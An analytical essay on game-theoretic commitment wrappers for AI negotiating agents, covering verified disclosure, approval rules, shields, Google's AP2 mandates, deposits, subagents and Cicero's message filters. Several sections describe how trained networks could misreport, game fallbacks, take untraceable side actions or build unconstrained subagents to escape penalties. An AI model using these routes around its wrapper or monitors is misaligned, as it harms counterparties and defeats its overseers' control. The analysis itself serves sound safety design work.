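Spot checks take less work than checking every report. In the experiments of *Verification Required* (2026), a language model has to persuade a receiver while trying to maximise its own payoff. Each claim it makes reduces that payoff, and it loses its whole reward for persuasion if a perfect checking tool catches a lie. The receiver has a limited budget for checks. Under a similar rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a caught liar gets 0, a false report is worth 5(1 − c) if a check happens with probability c. Honesty gives the higher payoff once c exceeds 0.4, so more than two reports in five would need checking.

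### Disclosure that can't be false

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) assumes this problem away and shows how much players can then achieve. Each player has private information, called its type, and submits a device that reads the other players' devices. The device decides how to act and which players to disclose the type to. A player can withhold its type but can't disclose a false one.

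In their example, two countries are about to fight over territory. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong. Country 2 could let inspectors in, but they would also discover its weak point, and country 1 could then attack it by surprise. A strong country 2 therefore keeps the inspectors out, and if country 1 thinks a strong army unlikely enough, they fight a war that both would rather avoid. With a conditional device, country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1's device commits country 1 to an agreed split of the territory and to no surprise attack.

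DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such games. Equilibria can reach any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what it could get when the others punish it, including all efficient ones. The devices disclose their types to each other and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits a different device, the others punish that player and don't disclose their types to it. An earlier theorem by the economist Françoise Forges, for games without disclosure, allowed only incentive-compatible payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton don't need that condition because players can't claim a false type. A player can only refuse to disclose its type, and the others punish refusal.

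Besides truthful disclosure, the result requires that the devices can read each other, that the players share a source of random numbers, and that those who punish can hide their own types from the player they punish. DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a version from programs that simulate each other. In this version a player can gain a little by deviating, at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where u is the highest payoff in the game and ε is the probability that a program cooperates without simulating further. With u = 5 and ε = 0.01 this is about 0.10. A player who shares its source code may also reveal its private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping code and private information in separate modules, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. They believe neural networks could replace parts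 of the program, but leave open how.

Verified disclosure doesn't help much if the decision depends on a learned component's reading of the disclosed fact. In their games the device acts on the disclosed type directly, but in `report_wrapper`, player 1 could prove that it is bound and player 2's network could still report "not bound".

### Inputs that the code can check

The remedy is to let ordinary code do the checking. The sensor buyer could ask sellers to enter their price in a form, and the wrapper would read the number without calling the model, so the model could not misreport it. But the buyer then couldn't deal with sellers who only write emails. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the host that runs player 1's wrapper could sign a statement of what it runs, and player 2's wrapper could verify the signature and cooperate without calling its network. Player 1 benefits from being believed,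 so it has good reason to supply the statement.

*Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts* (2026) studies a similar design, in which contracts let an agent change its beliefs only in response to evidence that has passed a check. It proves that if the set of valid evidence stays the same, changing a message's rhetoric, confidence or sender cannot alter the enforced update. The theorem fails if a contract also takes the sender's identity into account, even when it still requires valid evidence. For a wrapper, this means that a single remaining model call in the condition, such as one that judges whether a signed document "seems relevant", may be enough to bring the leak back.

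Code can verify the documents it receives, but not that it has received all the relevant ones. Azar (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Cryptography*, points out that a sender who sees the results can suppress the unfavourable ones even if everything it discloses is verifiably correct. Suppose player 2's wrapper defects if it receives a signed record of a test that player 1's agent failed, and a good agent fails 5% of tests by chance. If player 2's network can run 20 tests and choose which one to report, the probability that it has a failed test to report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The wrapper should choose the test itself or require all 20 results.

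*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) recounts a 1981 result from economics which suggests that a lack of evidence needn't be a big problem. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that a sender who can make verifiable statements ends up revealing everything. For example, a supplier whose sensors fail 1% of the time will prove it. Buyers then assume that suppliers who prove nothing are worse, so the next-best supplier proves its rate too, and so on until only the worst proves nothing. But this can fail when the receiver has only finitely many actions, and a wrapper that returns C or D has two. Suppose a buyer accepts sensors with an expected failure rate of up to 2%, and two equally common suppliers have rates of 1% and 3%. If both prove only that their rate is at most 3%, the buyer expects 2% and accepts both. The good supplier has nothing to gain by proving more, and the bad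 one gets a sale that it would lose if the buyer knew its rate. The wrapper can prevent this by demanding that each supplier prove a rate of 2% or better. Even a valid proof may describe facts that somebody has arranged for the purpose, such as a sham quote with a genuine signature.

### More reporters, and what to do without a report

When code cannot check a fact, the wrapper can query several networks and use the majority report. If three networks err independently with probability 0.1, the majority is wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, and the expected payoff with honest error rises from 2.89 to about 2.97. Majority voting does not correct bias if the same firm trains all three networks on its own payoff, because they will learn to make the same false report.

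Reports are more useful when they come from sources with different loyalties. *Mediated Cheap Talk Design* (2023) studies two informed senders who report to a trusted mediator, which then recommends an action to a receiver. Adding the second sender greatly enlarges the set of possible equilibria, and the paper works out when telling the truth is best for both senders. Suppose `report_wrapper` consults a neutral network as well as player 2's own, and defects only if both report "not bound". Even if player 2's network always reports "not bound", a bound player 1 faces defection only when the neutral network errs. With an error rate of 0.1, player 1 gets at least 2.7 and player 2 at most 3.2. The neutral network's report in effect determines the action, so both firms have to agree on who trains that network and who supplies its documents.

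The fallback also affects incentives. When the sensor buyer's model returns something that isn't a valid price, the wrapper repeats the last offer, perhaps $80 where the rule would have required $95. The buyer therefore saves money when its model fails to read an email, and training on those savings would reward such failures. If the fallback were the highest permitted offer, $100 or the lowest rival quote, each failure would cost the buyer money and training would improve the model's reading. Sellers might then send gibberish on purpose, but they couldn't get more than that maximum. This fallback doesn't stop the model from returning a valid but false price, because the wrapper uses it only when the price is invalid.

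Being equally generous in the Prisoner's Dilemma, by having the wrapper cooperate with probability r even after a "not bound" report, makes defection more attractive. With r = 1/3, a bound player 1 gets at least 1 on average, as much as under mutual defection, even if player 2's network always lies. But a player who always defects also benefits and now gets 1 + 4/3, or about 2.33. Player 1 expects 3 − 2q from staying bound, so it does better to defect once q exceeds 1/3. Without the generous fallback, that threshold is 2/3. The deposit avoids this problem because only a player who cooperated can collect it.

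## Proposals: when the network chooses the options the program judges

A firm can also write the wrapper so that the network only suggests options and the code has the last word, as the sensor buyer does with its list of approved contract terms. The general form is:

```
def approval_wrapper(situation):
    proposal = model.propose(situation)
    if approve(proposal):
        return proposal
    else:
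        return fallback
```

If `approve` is ordinary code and the model call has a time limit, this wrapper guarantees that its official action is either something `approve` accepts or the fallback. The other player is guaranteed only the option in that set that is worst for it. Suppose the approved payment deadlines are 30, 60 and 90 days, and the buyer trains the model to maximize the buyer's profit. The model will learn to suggest 90 days every time. On an order of 1,000 sensors at $100 each, a seller who borrows at 6% a year loses about $990, or about $1 per sensor, by waiting 90 days instead of 30. A seller who has read the list can add that dollar to the price. Adjusting the price is harder when `approve` is a general rule that accepts millions of possible contracts, because the seller may not know which is worst.

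### The fallback sets the value of approval

Many American school districts decide their budgets in a similar way. A board proposes a budget and the residents vote yes or no. If they vote no, the district gets an amount that the law fixes in advance, such as last year's budget or nothing. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed this procedure in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, assuming that the board wants the largest budget it can get, knows what the voters want and is the only body that can make a proposal. Voters approve any budget they like at least as much as the fallback, so the board proposes the largest one they will approve.

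Suppose a wrapper chooses a point between 0 and 1, and its ideal is 0.5, which could be what the owner wants or what the owner has promised the other player. The wrapper accepts any proposal at least as close to 0.5 as the fallback is. If the fallback is 0.1, which is 0.4 away from the ideal, the wrapper accepts everything from 0.1 to 0.9. A network that maximizes the number proposes 0.9, and the wrapper accepts it.

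| Fallback | Proposals the wrapper accepts | What the network gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.7 |

In every row the outcome is as far from 0.5 as the fallback, so the network gets the whole benefit of finding something better. Without an approval rule, the network would choose 1. The rule lowers the outcome by only 0.1 when the fallback is 0.1, and by 0.4 when the fallback is 0.4.

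In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge, the more expensive a new one the voters will accept, although the best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on the state of the old one. They also warn that a 1970s budget reform, which would have started every programme's review from zero, could give agencies more power, because legislators would approve almost any budget for a service they couldn't let lapse.

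A fallback of "do nothing" can be the worst choice, even though it looks cautious. Suppose an agent has to buy a spare part for a stopped production line, and each day without it costs $5,000. If the fallback is to buy nothing that day, a rule that compares the proposal with the fallback will accept a price of up to $5,000. If the fallback is a standing offer from the usual supplier at $1,200, the rule won't accept more than $1,200.

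The evidence in the paper is theoretical. Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test in Oregon, where the law let each district raise an amount based on its 1916 spending without a vote. Their model predicts that districts with a low 1916 figure will spend more, other things being equal, but in 1978 they were still developing the test. The model also assumes that the proposer knows what voters will accept. This fits wrappers better than elections, because a school board has to guess, whereas a network can read the published rule or find its limits by trial and error in training.

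Their voters also can't commit to a rule in advance, as a wrapper can. A voter who must choose between 0.7 and 0.1 will vote for 0.7, whatever she said beforehand, and the board knows it. A wrapper can commit to accepting only proposals from 0.4 to 0.6, even when the fallback is 0.1. The network then proposes 0.6 instead of 0.9. But the wrapper will sometimes reject a proposal that is better than the fallback. Suppose the only available option in one deal out of five is 0.7. The strict wrapper ends up at 0.1 in those deals, and its average distance from the ideal is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16. A wrapper that compares proposals with the fallback accepts 0.7 in those deals and 0.9 in the others, for an average distance of 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36. The strict rule is better here because the network proposes the highest number the wrapper will accept. If the network shared the wrapper's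 ideal and always proposed the option closest to 0.5, the strict rule would only make the wrapper reject proposals that are better than the fallback.

Competition between proposers also helps. If one network is rewarded for a high number, another is rewarded for a low one, and the wrapper takes whichever proposal is closer to 0.5, each gains by proposing a number slightly closer to 0.5 than the other's, until both propose 0.5. This fails if the same firm trained both networks on the same payoff, because both would propose 0.9.

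### Formal and real authority

A wrapper that could identify the best option wouldn't need a network to propose any. Usually the code can check a few features of a proposal, such as its price, but can't measure how good the proposal is overall. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) studies the same problem between a boss and a subordinate. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's directors but often have little control over what the directors do.

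In their model there are several possible projects, and nobody knows at first what each is worth. The boss learns this with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. An informed boss picks her favourite project, which is worth B to her. An uninformed boss doesn't pick a project herself, because some would be disastrous. If the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well their interests agree. She approves it, since αB is better than nothing. Leaving out the cost of gathering information, she expects

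EB + (1 − E)eαB.

If B = 10, α = 0.5 and e = 0.9, a boss who is always informed gets 10, and one who is informed half the time gets 5 + 2.25 = 7.25. A boss who is never informed gets 4.5, and her subordinate decides every case where he has something to propose, although she still has the right to overrule him.

A wrapper corresponds to a boss who is always informed about the features its code checks and never about the rest. The network has real authority over everything the code can't evaluate. How well the owner does on those features depends on α, which depends partly on how the network was trained.

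An uninformed boss can still use her veto if some projects would harm her and the subordinate can prove that his isn't one of them. Aghion and Tirole point out that she can then reject any project without such proof. A wrapper can likewise reject every supplier that lacks a valid safety certificate, which excludes dangerous suppliers and leaves the network to choose among the safe ones. The wrapper should get the certificate directly from the issuer, because in their model a subordinate whose interests differ enough from the boss's prefers to withhold information that would make his work easier for her to check.

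Some wrappers pass difficult proposals to a human. Aghion and Tirole's analysis suggests that this helps less when the human is busy. A boss with many subordinates learns less about each one's projects, and a boss facing an urgent decision investigates only briefly before approving. A network that sends one employee 300 requests a day, or sends each request a minute before its deadline, will have most of the real authority.

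### Shields

Engineers have a similar problem with controllers trained by trial and error. Such a controller may work well on average, but nobody can guarantee that it will never do something dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapts an older technique to these controllers. A program called a shield sits between the controller and the machine and blocks any action that could lead to a violation of the safety rules.

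Their example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. A controller opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to learn which water levels save energy. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and to spare the valve, each setting must last at least three seconds. They build the shield in five steps:

1. Write the safety rules in a formal language and translate them into an automaton, a simple machine that tracks whether the events so far have broken a rule.
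2. Write a rough model of the surroundings. Here, 1 to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and 0 to 1 litres a second flow out.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the controller chooses actions and the surroundings do anything that the model permits. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
4. Compute the "winning region", the set of states from which the controller can obey the rules forever, whatever the surroundings do.
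5. While the machine runs, permit an action only if it is certain to lead to a state in the winning region.

The resulting shield doesn't let the controller open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It has to act this early because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres a second with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. The shield can give the controller a list of safe actions to choose from, or check the controller's choice and replace it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rules hold whichever actions the controller prefers, so this is a guarantee in the sense used for wrappers.

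The proof assumes that the model of the surroundings is correct. If a change in water pressure raised the inflow to 3 litres a second, the shield could let the controller open the valve at 93 litres and the tank would overflow. The shield also needs correct information about the current state. If the gauge shows 80 litres when the tank holds 95, the shield will permit the wrong action. If a neural network reads the gauge from a camera image, the shield depends on a reading that may be wrong.

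A shield built this way also permits every action once it has observed something the model rules out. Alshiekh and colleagues count any behaviour outside the model as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work where the model is right. For a commitment, it would be safer to switch to the fallback when the model is shown to be wrong.

The designer can fix any safe action in advance as the replacement for an unsafe one, and the controller may learn to exploit it. Alshiekh and colleagues note that if training credits the controller's unsafe choice with the reward the replacement earned, the best policy may include unsafe choices. The shield still prevents any harm, but the controller can in effect select the replacement by proposing a forbidden action. A network can select a wrapper's fallback in the same way, so the fallback is always one of its options. Alshiekh and colleagues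 also let the controller submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

The shield is designed to interfere as little as possible, so the controller still makes every decision the safety rules leave open, including when to fill the tank and how much energy to use. A wrapper built on this principle would keep its promise to the other player but leave the network free to choose the worst permitted option for that player.

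How often a shield steps in isn't a reliable measure of how good it is. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) observes that a shield that never interferes always exists, since it can approve everything, but that it generally isn't correct. A long record without rejections could mean that the rule forbids nothing, that the network is well behaved, or that the network has learned to stay just inside the limit. Aghion and Tirole give a similar warning about counting how often bosses overrule subordinates, because subordinates don't propose what they expect the boss to reject.

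Many promises, such as "at most 10% of deliveries will be late", allow some failures. Checking each action separately may not be enough to keep these promises. If a wrapper accepts any step with a risk below 10% and the network takes two steps with a risk of 6% each, the total risk is 1 − 0.94² ≈ 11.6%. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that a common type of shield has this flaw and prove that no shield for such promises can be both safe and as permissive as possible.

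Their proof uses an example in which the permitted probability of failure is 0.5 and chance leads to one of two situations, each with probability 0.5. In each situation the agent can choose a safe action or one that certainly fails. An agent that chooses the failing action in only one situation keeps the promise, but one that chooses it in both breaks it. The shield observes only the situation that has arisen, so it can't tell these agents apart. To be safe, it must always block the failing action in at least one situation, which also blocks some agents that would have kept the promise. Heck and colleagues build shields that learn from records of past behaviour and become more permissive without losing safety, but these may need a great many records.

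Shields are getting easier to build when the environment is software. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that generates the model from a simulated grid world with a single command and computes the shield once, before training. In one of its worlds, an adversary chases the agent, and the tool computes the shield for the adversary's worst possible move. A firm negotiating with other firms has no such simulation of them. It can assume the worst about what they will do, but then its shield may block most useful deals.

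### Spending mandates for shopping agents

Shopping agents now work under approval rules of this kind. Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by AI agents, and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body known for its work on passkeys. According to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, version 0.2 added purchases without the user present and still has a pre-release number. Google's assistant Gemini already uses AP2 for purchases, and users can set a hard spending cap, according to Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*. In November, Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries* that card payments were available in the United States through Visa and Mastercard tokens.

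The protocol works with signed documents called mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps for a purchase without the user present:

1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate, which lists constraints on what it may buy and how it may pay.
2. The user reviews and approves the constraints on a screen that no language model controls.
3. The agent finds a product, and the merchant sends it a signed checkout with the exact contents of the order.
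4. The agent signs a "closed" mandate for that checkout with its own key.
5. The merchant checks the order against the constraints, and the firm that supplies the payment credentials checks the payment. Both must use ordinary code for this, even if they use language models elsewhere.

If a check fails, the purchase doesn't go through and the agent gets a signed rejection. The agent must not present another open mandate until it has that rejection, which stops it from using one approval for several purchases. The specification treats the agent as a potential attacker, and other firms run the checks. The user therefore has to trust those firms, but not the agent's own software, to enforce the limits.

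According to TecnoAndroid's *Google Wallet, con Agents segui gli acquisti fatti da Gemini*, the limits on a Gemini purchase include the item, the budget, an expiry date and the authorised shops. A purchase can stay within these limits and still be a poor one. If a user asks for a phone charger, sets a cap of $40 and authorises three shops, the agent could buy a suitable charger for $39 when another of the shops sells an equally good one for $18. The merchant and the payment firm see only the checkout they are sent, so they can't know that the agent passed over a cheaper charger. The mandates are useful evidence in a dispute about what the user authorised, but a user who overpaid did authorise the purchase. TecnoAndroid adds that Google Wallet doesn't handle refunds, so she has to turn to the seller or her bank.

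The agent also drafts the constraints that the user signs. If it suggests a cap of $40 where $25 would have been enough, a user who doesn't know the usual price may well accept it.

AP2 also has a mode in which the user approves the exact checkout before the agent pays. But again she sees only what the agent has chosen, and her alternative is to do the shopping herself. If that would take half an hour and she values her time at $20 an hour, she does no worse by approving a charger that costs $10 too much.

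## Actions that never pass through the program

A shopping agent's mandates cover what it buys and how it pays, but not whatever else it can do with a browser and an email account, such as posting a review of the shop or passing on its owner's address. The sensor buyer's wrapper has the same gap, because its model can use the firm's other accounts to hurt the seller.

### A kept promise that hurts

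Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma submit `list_wrapper`, in the version that returns D to strangers. Both programs return C and both players get 3. The two firms then work together, and player 1's network copies a customer list that player 2 shared for the project. This raises player 1's payoff to 3 + g and lowers player 2's to 3 − h. Mutual defection would have given player 2 a payoff of 1, so once h reaches R − P = 2, player 2 does no better than if both had defected. If g = 2 and h = 3, the payoffs are 5 and 0, the same as if player 1's program had returned D while player 2's returned C.

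Player 2's network may be able to do the same thing. With g = 1 and h = 2, the payoffs are as follows, with player 1's first:

| | Player 2 holds back | Player 2 takes the side action |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 takes the side action** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The side actions create another Prisoner's Dilemma outside the programs. Each player does better by taking the side action whatever the other does, so both get 2 when they could have had 3.

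Whether the wrappers were still worth having depends on whether the side action was possible without cooperation. If the networks could have harmed each other anyway, say with fake reviews, then without wrappers both players would have defected, taken the side action and got 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the wrappers still add 2 each. But player 1's network could copy the customer list only because the firms were cooperating. If g = 1 and h = 4, firms that cooperate and then copy each other's lists get 0 each, when they would have got 1 each by defecting from the start.

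### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit can deter an agent from defecting when a third party sees both official actions. Side actions are harder, because somebody has to notice them and trace them to the right agent. Suppose this happens with probability d, and player 1 then forfeits a deposit D. The side action gains it g − dD on average, so the deposit deters it if

D ≥ g/d.

If g = 1 and the chance of detection is one in four, the deposit must be at least 4, which is more than the 3 that player 1 earns from the deal. If the chance is one in a hundred, the deposit must be at least 100.

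Mistakes by the third party raise the required deposit. If it wrongly blames an innocent player with probability f, a player who holds back can still lose the deposit, so the condition becomes D ≥ g/(d − f). With d = 0.25 and f = 0.05, the deposit has to be 5, and an innocent player loses 0.25 per deal on average. If the forfeited deposit goes to player 2, player 2 also has a reason to make false accusations.

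A deposit just large enough to deter one side action is too small to deter several. Suppose each side action gains the network g = 1 and is detected independently with probability d = 0.25, and the deposit is D = 4. If the network takes four side actions, the chance that the third party catches at least one is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%, so the network gains 4 and expects to lose only 2.73. Deterring all four together takes a deposit of about 5.85.

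The bigger difficulty is that g and d differ from one side action to the next. The deposit has to cover the largest ratio g/d among all the actions the network could take, and nobody can list them all for a network with a browser. A firm that trains its network on profit after forfeits will also push it towards the actions with the highest ratio, such as small harms that are nearly impossible to trace.

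### Effort moves to what nobody measures

Side actions may not be rare, and the wrapper itself may encourage them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking and to drill whatever the test covered. Some teachers went further. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

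In the simplest version of Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides attention between two tasks and finds an hour on either equally tiring. If only one task earns extra pay, the worker spends every hour on it. Suppose a builder would happily work 40 hours on a house for a fixed fee. Careful work is hard to measure but punctuality is easy to measure, and a house built without care is worthless. With a fixed fee, the builder has no reason to refuse if the owner asks him to divide the 40 hours sensibly. With a bonus for punctuality, he spends no time on care, and the house is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in this case has no bonus.

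A wrapper produces a similar shift in a network that a firm trains on profit. Against a listed opponent, `list_wrapper` returns C whatever the network does, so the network can affect the firm's profit only through its other actions, and training can shape only those. This goes a little beyond Holmstrom and Milgrom, whose workers have limited attention, because software can often do both tasks. Its reward still depends only on the task that affects profit.

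Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies carry over fairly well. Fixed pay corresponds to not training the network on profit. They also find that an employer should restrict workers' side activities most tightly where the main work is hardest to measure and reward. They would let a salesperson on commission make more personal calls during working hours than a bureaucrat on a salary, because the commission already gives the salesperson a reason to work. A network that earns nothing through its wrapper is like the bureaucrat and should have few other tools. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. The sensor buyer could use one model with no internet connection to read prices and another to arrange deliveries.

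### Promises about the network's instructions

The firm could promise that the network's instructions will forbid side actions. Economists have studied a similar promise, in which a firm's owner uses a manager's contract to influence a competitor.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, consider two firms that each choose how much to produce. Each owner wants profit but can pay the manager for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. Suppose the price is 100 minus total output and each unit costs 20 to make. Their formulas then give these profits:

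| What the managers maximize | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximize profit | 711 | 711 |
| Manager 1 maximizes revenue, manager 2 profit | 800 | 400 |
| Both put a weight of 0.2 on profit and 0.8 on revenue | 512 | 512 |

A manager who is paid for revenue ignores costs, so he produces 40 units instead of about 27. The other manager knows this and cuts back to 20, because the extra output lowers the price. Firm 1 earns more because its manager isn't trying to maximize its profit. But both owners can do this, and in the resulting equilibrium (the last row), both earn less than if they had paid their managers for profit. When firms choose prices instead of quantities, the effect reverses. Owners pay managers to hold sales down, and both firms charge more.

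All of this requires each manager to know the other's contract. Fershtman and Judd assume this and argue that in practice managers would learn each other's incentives over time. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, considers secret contracts. If everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between owner and agent, and the two have the same preferences over income and effort, then secret contracts lead to the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as no delegation. In the example, firm 2 can't respond to a contract it doesn't see. Firm 1 then does best to have its manager maximize profit, firm 2 expects that, and both earn 711.

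Instructions to a network are usually secret in this sense. In the table of side actions above, each player gains by taking the side action whatever the other does, so a firm that could secretly drop the prohibition would do so, and the other firm knows it. Katz also identifies an exception that matters more in practice, which is that a term addressing a problem between owner and agent can work as a commitment by accident. If a firm forbids its network to email strangers because it fears fines for spam, other firms can believe the rule is real, since the firm would want it anyway.

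Sometimes the other side can see that a delegate exists, but not what its instructions are. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, use a game in which player 1 either offers player 2 $1 and keeps $5, or offers $5 and keeps $1. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Without a delegate, player 2 accepts $1, so player 1 offers $1. Now suppose player 2 can hire a delegate at some cost, and pay the delegate only for refusing $1 or accepting $5. Player 1 can't read the contract, but it can infer that nobody would pay for a delegate just to accept $1, and so it can offer $5. The game also has an equilibrium in which player 2 doesn't delegate, but Koçkesen and Ok argue that it is less plausible. This reasoning is weaker for AI agents, because firms use them to save money, so a seller who meets one learns little about how tough its instructions are.

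Even a contract that player 1 knows about can fail as a commitment, because its parties can change it later. Suppose player 2 uses no delegate and signs a contract to pay a bank $1.50 if it accepts any offer. Accepting $1 would then lose player 2 money, so player 1, knowing of the contract, offers $5. But if player 1 offers $1 anyway, player 2 can ask the bank to settle for 50 cents. The bank agrees because it would get nothing if player 2 rejected the offer. Player 1 can foresee this and offer $1 from the start. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), in *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, point out that contracts lose their strategic effect when the parties can renegotiate without friction.

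If the bank can't see which offer player 2 received, player 2 could make the same plea after an offer of $5, when the bank is due its full $1.50. A bank that expects player 1 to have offered $5 therefore refuses to settle, and the commitment survives. In some other games, the commitment fails despite the same lack of information.

A firm that runs its own network can rewrite the network's instructions between messages without anyone else's consent, because only the wrapper is assumed to be fixed. The firm could instead store the instructions with a host that both sides trust and give up the right to change them alone. Changes made before the firm does this may be harmless. *Observable and Renegotiable Contracts as Commitments to Cooperate* analyses two competing firms whose owners can renegotiate their managers' contracts until the contracts become common knowledge. It finds that the contracts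 keep their strategic value, and that the owners can even use them to reach the highest joint profit, which is bad for their customers.

### Agents that make other agents

A wrapper binds one agent, and that agent may be able to start a second one without a wrapper. Researchers call this the subagent problem. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Stuart Armstrong describes a robot on a grid that earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its designers want to stop it from gaining too much power, which a red button represents. The robot is penalized whenever it could reach the red button sooner than if it had done nothing. It starts eight moves from the red button, and the short corridor to the blue button passes closer than that, so the robot has to take a long detour to avoid the penalty.

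The robot can instead assemble a second robot from parts lying nearby and send that down the short corridor. The first robot stays where it is, still eight moves from the red button, so it incurs no penalty and gets the reward early. It has to give up control of the second robot, which it does by fixing that robot's program before switching it on. If it could still order the second robot to the red button, its own power to reach that button would have increased, and the penalty would apply.

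Armstrong's general lesson is that the penalty depends on what the agent could do later, so the agent can escape it by restricting its own later choices. This is a problem for anyone who relies on commitments, because an agent also makes a commitment by giving up later choices. Armstrong designed the trick himself for a toy world, and no trained system discovered it. It also fails against some penalties. For example, if the designers penalise the robot for losing power, and it has to give its own legs to the second robot, it incurs the penalty because it can no longer reach the red button itself.

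Suppose the sensor buyer's wrapper commits the buyer not to order from the seller's rival for a year. The model could open an account with a purchasing service, fund it and leave a standing order with the rival that the model can't cancel, without the wrapper itself placing any order with the rival.

A rule against creating other agents needs a definition of "agent". *Tackling the subagent problem* warns that an imperfect definition gives the agent an excuse to create a subagent that falls just outside it. In Armstrong's grid, a boulder rolling down the corridor could do the second robot's job, though nobody would call it an agent. Commercial contracts often extend a promise to a firm's affiliates and anyone acting on its behalf, and a court later decides who that includes. A dozen lines of code can't make that judgment, so the rule would need a third party to look at the outcome, as the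 deposit does.

Leskelä notes that even if an agent makes itself fully readable, it would take a lot of work to check that it hadn't secretly changed something in its surroundings beforehand. For example, the model could have left its standing order the day before the firm published the wrapper.

An agent can also make a commitment by creating another agent. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an AI can hand its remaining decisions to a successor that it has trained to bargain in a particular way. The other party then has to examine the successor as well. DiGiovanni also suggests keeping an agent's basic commitments separate from the part that may renegotiate them, and making that part's conditions explicit.

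### Messages

Most bargaining agents write messages, which gives them at least one outlet besides the official action. The best-known attempt to control such messages is Cicero, an AI that Meta built in 2022 to play the board game Diplomacy. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing binds them to what they said. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy (2022)* presents Cicero as the first AI to reach human level at the game. Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league, sent 5,277 messages and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

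Cicero had a planner that chose moves and a language model that wrote the messages. Meta describes how they worked together:

1. The system predicted what each player would do, using the board and the conversation.
2. The planner refined the prediction and formed an intent, a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to.
3. The language model wrote several candidate messages based on the board, the conversation and the intent.
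4. Filters removed nonsense and messages that didn't fit the intent, and favoured messages that helped Cicero's position.

This tied each message to Cicero's plan when it was sent, but not to the moves Cicero finally made, since it could plan again as the conversation went on. Cicero could make an ally a sincere promise at the start of a turn and attack that ally at the end of it.

A system whose filters drop messages that would hurt its own position can also mislead by silence, because it can send only true sentences and still hold back one that an ally needed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation (2024)* notes that players who plan a betrayal often hide it behind carefully worded messages that need not be outright lies. The study recorded the moves players intended before they talked, extracted the promised moves from their messages, and compared both with the moves they finally made. This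 separates promises that a player never meant to keep from those the player dropped later. Cicero beat human players on tactics but was worse than they were at deceiving and persuading.

These filters are themselves learned, so they can reduce misleading messages but can't guarantee there are none. Cicero sent about 130 messages per game. If one message in a hundred misled somebody despite the filters, about 73% of games would include at least one misleading message.

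With a wrapper, by contrast, the official action is credible, but the messages may undermine it, as the sensor buyer's threat of bad reviews would. The simplest solution is to let the wrapper write the messages from a fixed template, with blanks for the price and the approved terms, but then the buyer can't explain an unusual request or answer a question that the template doesn't cover.

### Checking every action

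Complete mediation, a computer security principle for problems like this, requires a system to check every access to every object. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. If an operating system checks permissions when a program opens a file but also lets the program read the disk directly, the program can bypass the check.

A wrapper meets this standard if everything the network produces goes only to the wrapper. The network then has no side actions, because each output is a report or a proposal that the code can refuse. A model that reads an email and returns a number can work this way. An agent with a web browser and a command line rarely does, because the wrapper can check each request but not its consequences. A web form can order a part, post a review or hire a person. The code can check the site's address against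 a list, but one site may allow all three. If the wrapper uses a second network to predict what a request would do, its guarantee again depends on a network being right.

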